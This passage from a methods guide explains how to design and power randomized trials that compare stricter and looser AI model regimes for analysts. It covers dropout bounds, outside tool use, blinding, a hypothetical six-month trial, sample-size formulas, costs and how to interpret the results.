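As in the retail experiment, the calculation assumes that the regime affects dropout in one direction only, so that anyone who would stay under the strict regime would also stay under the loose one. This could easily be false. An analyst who wants to stay sharp might leave the loose arm because the AI does too much of her thinking, but would have been happy with hints in the strict arm. Lee notes that data on assignment, outcomes and who remains can't test the assumption. Even if dropout rates are equal, the arms may not be comparable, because each may have lost a different kind of person. Researchers can at least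 compare the starting scores and habits of those who remain in each arm.

Without the assumption, researchers can still calculate a range if enough people stay, but it will be wider. At most 25 of every 100 people would leave under the strict regime and at most 10 under the loose one, so at least 65 would stay under both. Researchers then have to trim both arms to 65 by removing 25 scores from the loose arm and 10 from the strict one. Lee credits this approach to Zhang and Rubin.

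All these ranges describe the effect only on people who would stay under either regime, and leave out those whom the strict regime drove away, who may matter most to an employer. To include everyone, researchers can fill in the missing scores with the lowest and highest possible values. On a scale from 0 to 100, the strict arm's average could then be anywhere from 54 to 79 and the loose arm's from 63 to 73, so the difference could be anything from −19 to +16. In Lee's study, this method put the effect on wages between about −75% and +80%, while his trimming method ruled out a loss of more than 3.7% or a gain of more than 11.2%.

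The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the abstention experiment. To even out completion, researchers would have to trim about 14% of the two-week group. If loneliness scores roughly follow a bell curve, trimming moves the group's average by about 0.25 SD in either direction, so an effect of −0.10 SD becomes a range from −0.35 to +0.15. Using changes in each person's loneliness would narrow the range, because changes vary less than scores, but perhaps not enough to exclude zero. The one-direction assumption is doubtful here too, since the larger bonus may have kept some people in the two-week group while the hardship drove others out.

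### Taking refused work elsewhere

People who stay in a trial may still do some of their work outside it. When Ruth's assistant won't draft a conclusion, she can turn to another chatbot on her phone, much as some of the programming students did. Her report may then score as well as Karim's, and the two regimes will look alike even though an outside chatbot did part of the work in one of them.

Researchers could try to block other assistants, as Zhao and colleagues did. Their software also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, so it could detect messages sent from a phone as well as the computer. But someone who used a different assistant on a phone would have gone undetected unless they admitted it, which could have cost them the $80 bonus. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard that covers human trials of chemical and biological risk, says evaluators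 usually can't prevent every breach and asks them to report what they did about it.

A trial that blocks other tools estimates the effect of a strict regime when people have no alternative. Most employers can't block every other assistant, so they need to know what happens when people can switch. It is therefore usually better to allow outside tools and record their use.

The simplest way to record use of other AI tools is to include a short question in every set report, worded the same in both arms. Participants say whether another AI tool helped, with which part, and whether they had first asked the assigned assistant. They will answer honestly only if the answer can't reduce their pay or reach their manager. With their consent, software on their work computers can also record which AI services they opened and for how long, without saving what they wrote. The assistant's own logs may contain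 clues too, for instance if a participant pastes in a finished paragraph and asks for comments just after a refusal. All of these methods will miss some use, particularly on phones.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. It also recommends estimating the effect among people who comply, as a check on the main comparison of everyone as assigned. This estimate works best when assignment affects people only through the tool they use. It often won't work well in a guardrail trial, because the refusals may cause someone like Ruth not to comply, and an estimate that assumes the regime had no effect on her would be wrong.

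### What participants know

Researchers can't hide an assistant's refusals the way a dummy pill can hide who receives a drug. Even if they leave out the labels "strict" and "loose", an analyst whose assistant declines to write conclusions will soon notice, and may compare it with a colleague's. She might then work harder to show that she doesn't need the help, or put in less effort because she feels she was given the worse assistant. Either reaction would become part of the measured effect, although it might not occur if everyone at the firm had the same rules.

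The problem can be serious in a small trial. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), all five participants were co-authors of the study, so they knew what it was testing. They tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without, and the agent saved them time. The paper acknowledges that their role as co-authors could have affected their behaviour. As a partial remedy, the researchers recorded and published detailed logs of the sessions.

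Participants in a guardrail trial don't need to know what the researchers expect. The consent form can truthfully say that the trial compares several ways for an assistant to respond, and that nobody yet knows which works best. Researchers should ask participants before random assignment which version they think would help them more, and at the end what they believe the study was testing. If the guardrails appear to help only people who expected them to, expectation may be part of the cause.

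Scorers can remain blind to the assignments even when participants can't. Someone outside the team should remove names, file histories and remarks about the assistant from the reports, then shuffle those from both arms together. Under the guidelines, researchers should also state separately whether participants, staff, scorers and analysts knew the assignments. Analysts can work with arms labelled only A and B until they have decided how to treat dropouts and outside tools, since those decisions could otherwise favour the result they hope for.

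Blind scorers can't prevent bias in outcomes that participants rate themselves. In the abstention experiment, participants knew they had gone two weeks without AI when they reported how lonely they felt, and some may have expected to feel better. A guardrail trial has the same weakness when it asks people whether their assistant is a good partner.

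## A worked design for a six-month trial

The trial below is hypothetical, and several of its numbers are planning guesses. It is designed to test two competing expectations, that constraints damage a working partnership and that they protect the person's own ability with tolerable harm to the joint work.

Before collecting data, researchers should write down what result each hypothesis predicts. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, did this for a second round of tests about ten days after the first. If AI help led to lasting learning, the participants who had received it should keep their advantage. If only the unassisted participants kept their gains, that would mean the benefit of AI help had not lasted once the system was removed.

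### Two regimes on one model

Analysts from many firms join individually, at most one per team, so teammates can't share an assistant. A lottery assigns each analyst to one of two regimes. Both regimes use the same pinned model, ban on dangerous content, and instructions on tone and length.

Under the full-answer regime, the assistant answers whatever the analyst asks and keeps notes on every project, as Karim's does. Under the attempt-first regime, it asks the analyst for an attempt, then criticises it and fills in the gaps. It deletes its notes on a project once the analyst delivers the report. This regime is milder than Ruth's, because the analyst always gets help in the end.

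Some evidence supports this way of dividing the work. Fan describes a preregistered trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD on most of the measured dimensions, but it is unclear how far this result applies to market reports.

The trial tests two rules together, so if analysts under the attempt-first regime write worse reports, the cause could be the time they spend on attempts or the missing project notes.

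A four-arm version would separate the two rules by combining full answers or attempt-first with full or limited memory, much as Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness and memory independently. With 860 people, each arm would have 215, but each rule's average effect would still be estimated by comparing 430 people with 430. Detecting an interaction, such as attempt-first doing more harm when memory is also limited, would take four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The four-arm design would also leave only 215 people per package for comparing the two original packages. Two arms are therefore better for an employer choosing between those packages, and four for a researcher who wants to know why one works better.

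### The calendar

The analysts spend six months under their assigned regime, with a month before and a month after in which everyone has the same assistant.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone writes one set report with the common assistant and takes the first unaided test. The lottery then assigns the regimes |
| 1–6 | Everyone writes one set report a month under their regime and otherwise uses the assistant as they like |
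| 3 | Second unaided test |
| 4 or 5 | The assistant is unavailable for three working days |
| 6 | Third unaided test |
| 7 | Everyone returns to the common assistant and writes a last set report |

In month 7, the post-period, all analysts use the same assistant, which answers in full but keeps no notes on past projects. Analysts in each arm therefore find part of it unfamiliar. Because the assistant is the same for everyone, any remaining gap between the arms probably reflects lasting changes in the analysts.

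The analysts start in three waves a month apart, assigned by lottery. Everyone taking part in a given calendar month writes the same report, so newcomers can be compared with more experienced users. The trial takes ten calendar months. If the provider promises to keep the model available for a year after its release, the first wave has to start within two months of the release.

A lottery also decides when analysts lose the assistant. Half of each arm loses it just before the month 4 report and gets it back a day before the deadline. The other half loses it just after handing in the month 5 report. Comparing the two halves of each arm therefore shows the initial drop in performance in month 4 and how much of it remains in month 5.

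The unaided tests give analysts some practice working alone, which might preserve some of the skill they would otherwise lose by using a full-answer assistant. Both arms take the same tests, so the comparison is fair, but its results apply to analysts who work alone at least occasionally. In month 6, each analyst is randomly assigned to take the unaided test before or after writing the set report, so that tiredness and practice don't always favour the same task.

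### One primary outcome and a fixed analysis

A trial that measures ten outcomes will often find a difference in at least one of them by chance. Most trials therefore name a single primary outcome. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, a review of 138 trials, found that 15% named more than one.

The primary outcome is the quality of the set reports, averaged over months 1 to 6. Four judges score each report blind. The researchers compare analysts by the group they were assigned to, adjusting for each person's month 0 score and the wave they joined. An analyst who hands in nothing gets the lowest score for that month if they are still in the study. If they have left, the score counts as missing. The researchers also repeat the analysis without the month 4 reports, in case the interruption affected the result.

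The preregistration lists two secondary comparisons between the arms, one of the monthly trend in report scores and one of unaided scores at month 6. Everything else is supporting evidence, including the richness indicators, the use of outside tools, recovery from the interruption and the gap in month 7. The researchers group these measures into families and correct for the number of tests in each, as Kirk and colleagues did.

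The main analysis uses every recorded score, including those from analysts who later left. It assumes that they would have gone on to score like similar analysts who stayed. To test that assumption, the researchers lower the scores assumed for the missing analysts in one arm step by step until the conclusion changes. If it changes only when those scores are implausibly low, dropout is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also report attrition bounds.

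### How many people the trial needs

The calculations assume a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the usual formula for comparing two arms at one time:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference in SD)²

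To detect a difference of 0.2 SD, the trial needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people per arm. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

A baseline and repeated scores reduce that number. The standard source is Frison and Pocock (1992), in *Repeated measures in clinical trials*. If a trial has one baseline score and *r* later scores, all correlated at ρ, researchers multiply the number of people by

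(1 + (*r* − 1) × ρ) / *r* − ρ²

The first part is the variance of a person's average score, which falls as good and bad months cancel out. The second part is the variation that the baseline score already predicts. With six monthly scores and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is

(1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6 − 0.6² = 0.667 − 0.36 ≈ 0.307

and the trial needs about 120 people per arm.

Further reports would add little. Twelve reports in the same six months would reduce the number only to about 107. Vickers (2003), in *How many repeated measures in repeated measures designs?*, finds little value in taking more than about seven measurements in most trials, and shows that too many can harm a trial. In one trial of a treatment for nerve pain, patients had to record their pain four times a day for two four-week periods, and 46% dropped out.

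The correlation of 0.6 is a guess taken from medicine. Frison (1994), in *Analysis of repeated measures in clinical trials using summary statistics*, describes it as common in practice. But Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between baseline and later scores in 20 trials, and lower correlations when the measurements were further apart.

Unreliable judges would also lower the correlation. If a single judge scored each report and was as inconsistent as the judges in the retail experiment, the correlation between two reports by the same analyst could not exceed about 0.47, even if the analyst's true standing never changed. With four such judges per report, the limit is 0.78, so a correlation of 0.6 is plausible.

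The table shows how much the assumptions matter, before any allowance for dropout.

| Comparison | Assumptions | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality in one month, difference of 0.2 SD | No baseline | 392 |
| Unaided score at month 6, difference of 0.2 SD | Correlation of 0.6 with the first test | 251 |
| Average of six reports, difference of 0.2 SD | All correlations 0.6 | 120 |
| Average of six reports, difference of 0.2 SD | Correlations of 0.7 between later reports and 0.5 with the baseline | 196 |
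| Trend in report quality, difference of 0.04 SD a month | Individual trends vary by 0.1 SD a month in both arms | 322 |
| Trend in report quality, difference of 0.04 SD a month | Individual trends vary by 0.15 SD a month in one arm | 384 |

### Why stability needs more people

The trend is the part of stability that the monthly scores measure best, and it still requires far more people than average quality does. Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give the formula:

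people per arm = 2 × 7.84 × (variance of individual trends + error variance / *S*) / (difference in trend)²

*S* measures how widely the reports are spread over time. To calculate it, researchers take each report's distance in months from the middle of the period, square the distances and add them up. For months 1 to 6 this gives

2.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 2.5² = 17.5

If individual trends have a standard deviation of 0.1 SD a month, their variance is 0.01. An error variance of 0.4 matches the earlier correlation of 0.6. The number of people per arm is then

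15.68 × (0.01 + 0.4 / 17.5) / 0.04² ≈ 322

A difference of 0.04 SD a month adds up to 0.2 SD between month 1 and month 6. Detecting that trend takes more than two and a half times as many people as detecting a difference of 0.2 SD in average quality. One reason is that a trend depends mainly on the earliest and latest reports, whereas every report contributes equally to an average. Another is that analysts under the same regime improve at different rates. Extra reports or better judges can't remove that variation, and even with perfectly accurate scores the trial would need 98 people per arm.

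Estimating the trend is worth the extra resources because an average can hide the pattern that the two sides disagree about. Suppose analysts in the attempt-first arm start 0.1 SD behind the other arm and finish 0.1 SD ahead, with a steady change in between. Their six-month average would equal the other arm's, so a trial comparing only averages, with 120 people per arm, would probably find no difference and miss the reversal.

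The plan's weakest assumptions are about trends. Nash, Morgan and colleagues (2021) note in *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* that researchers often don't know how much individual trends vary, so a pilot should estimate this first. The variation may also differ between the arms. If the attempt-first regime teaches some analysts and drives others away from hard problems, their trends could vary by 0.15 SD a month, and the trial would need 384 people per arm.

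The formula also assumes the gap changes at a constant rate. People may adapt mostly in the first few conversations, so the researchers should also plan a simpler comparison of the gap in months 1 and 2 with the gap in months 5 and 6.

Recovery is even harder to compare. The interruption splits each arm of 322 people in half, leaving four groups of 161. With adjustment for earlier scores, the trial could reliably detect a difference between the regimes in the initial loss only if that difference were about 0.31 SD or more.

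### Dropout and cost

The trial recruits enough people to measure the trend, which is also enough for the average and the unaided tests. If 25% drop out, it needs 322 / 0.75 ≈ 430 people per arm, or 860 in total. This is slightly cautious, because people who leave late still provide several scores.

Each analyst is paid for 12 hours, one for each of the eight set reports and three unaided tests, plus one for questionnaires. At $50 an hour, this comes to

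860 × 12 × $50 = $516,000

If four judges spend ten minutes on each report and test, judging will take about 6,300 hours and add $315,000 to the cost at the same rate. The team also has to pay for its own staff and the assistant.

A dropout rate of 25% may be too low. The patent-law experiment lost almost a third of its participants in three months. If analysts left at the rate seen in the steering trial, only about 55% would remain after six months. The trial would then need 586 people per arm, and pay for participants would rise to about $703,000. Monthly reports are less demanding than daily conversations, so the actual dropout rate may fall between 25% and about 45%.

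Early retention can also be misleading. In one experiment in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), 93.6% of people who had a neutral conversation with an AI returned after ten days, compared with 92.8% of those whose conversation addressed a misconception. After two months, the figures were 80.0% and 88.0%. The team should therefore set aside some money to follow up with people who leave late.

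### When to stop early

An early difference in report quality is usually a poor reason to stop this trial, because the drawbacks of a strict regime probably appear before its benefits.

A committee independent of the researchers reviews the results once, after the last wave's third report. It stops the trial only if one arm's average report quality is more than 0.3 SD behind the other's across the whole 99.9% confidence interval. With about 370 people still in each arm, stopping would require an observed gap of roughly 0.45 SD. This strict threshold makes a false alarm unlikely and barely affects the final test. The staggered starts weaken the protection, because the first wave will already be in its fifth month when the committee reviews the results.

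Other problems call for a quicker response:

- If either assistant gives out dangerous content, the team pauses both arms until it has fixed the fault.
- If a regime check shows that the rules have drifted, the team restores them and records the dates.
- If the provider withdraws the model early, both regimes end on the same day, and the researchers analyse the scores collected up to then.

Analysts can stop using the assistant at any time and still be paid for the reports and tests. The assistant should also have something like the "Report Harm" button in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants in that trial used the button only for technical faults.

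### What each result would mean

In the table below, "similar" means that the whole 95% confidence interval lies within 0.2 SD of zero. "Better" and "worse" mean that the interval excludes zero and extends beyond 0.2 SD. All results describe the attempt-first arm relative to the full-answer arm.

| Average report quality | Trend in report quality | Unaided score at month 6 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
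| Worse | Not catching up | Similar or worse | Favours the view that constraints damage the partnership |
| Similar or better | Catching up or pulling ahead | Better | Favours the view that limits protect ability |
| Worse | Not catching up | Better | Leaves both standing, since each is right about one outcome |
| Similar | No clear difference | Similar | Counts against both for these two regimes |
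| Interval too wide to classify | Unclear | Interval too wide to classify | Leaves both standing, for lack of evidence |

With the third result, an employer's choice would depend on how much work its analysts do alone.

The fourth and fifth results are easy to confuse. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that researchers can't infer equal performance from a non-significant difference. If 322 people per arm complete the trial, the margin of error will be about 0.09 SD for average report quality and 0.12 SD for unaided scores, so the trial has a reasonable chance of showing that the arms perform similarly if they do.

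A shrinking gap is also hard to interpret, because either arm may have moved. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, the advantage of discussing a misconception with an AI over having a neutral AI conversation shrank by 15.8 points between ten days and two months, and about 62% of that change came from movement in the neutral group. Similarly, the attempt-first arm could appear to catch up because analysts given full answers have become careless. The researchers should therefore report each arm's scores as well as the gap.

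The table does not cover every combination of results. For example, the attempt-first arm might catch up in report quality while its analysts do no better unaided. They may have learned to get more from the assistant, in which case the logs should contain better attempts and more useful exchanges. They may also have started using another chatbot for their work. If outside use rose over the same months, the improvement would be weak evidence for the attempt-first rule. If these analysts brought fewer hard problems to the assistant over time, the partnership would have narrowed even though the reports looked fine.
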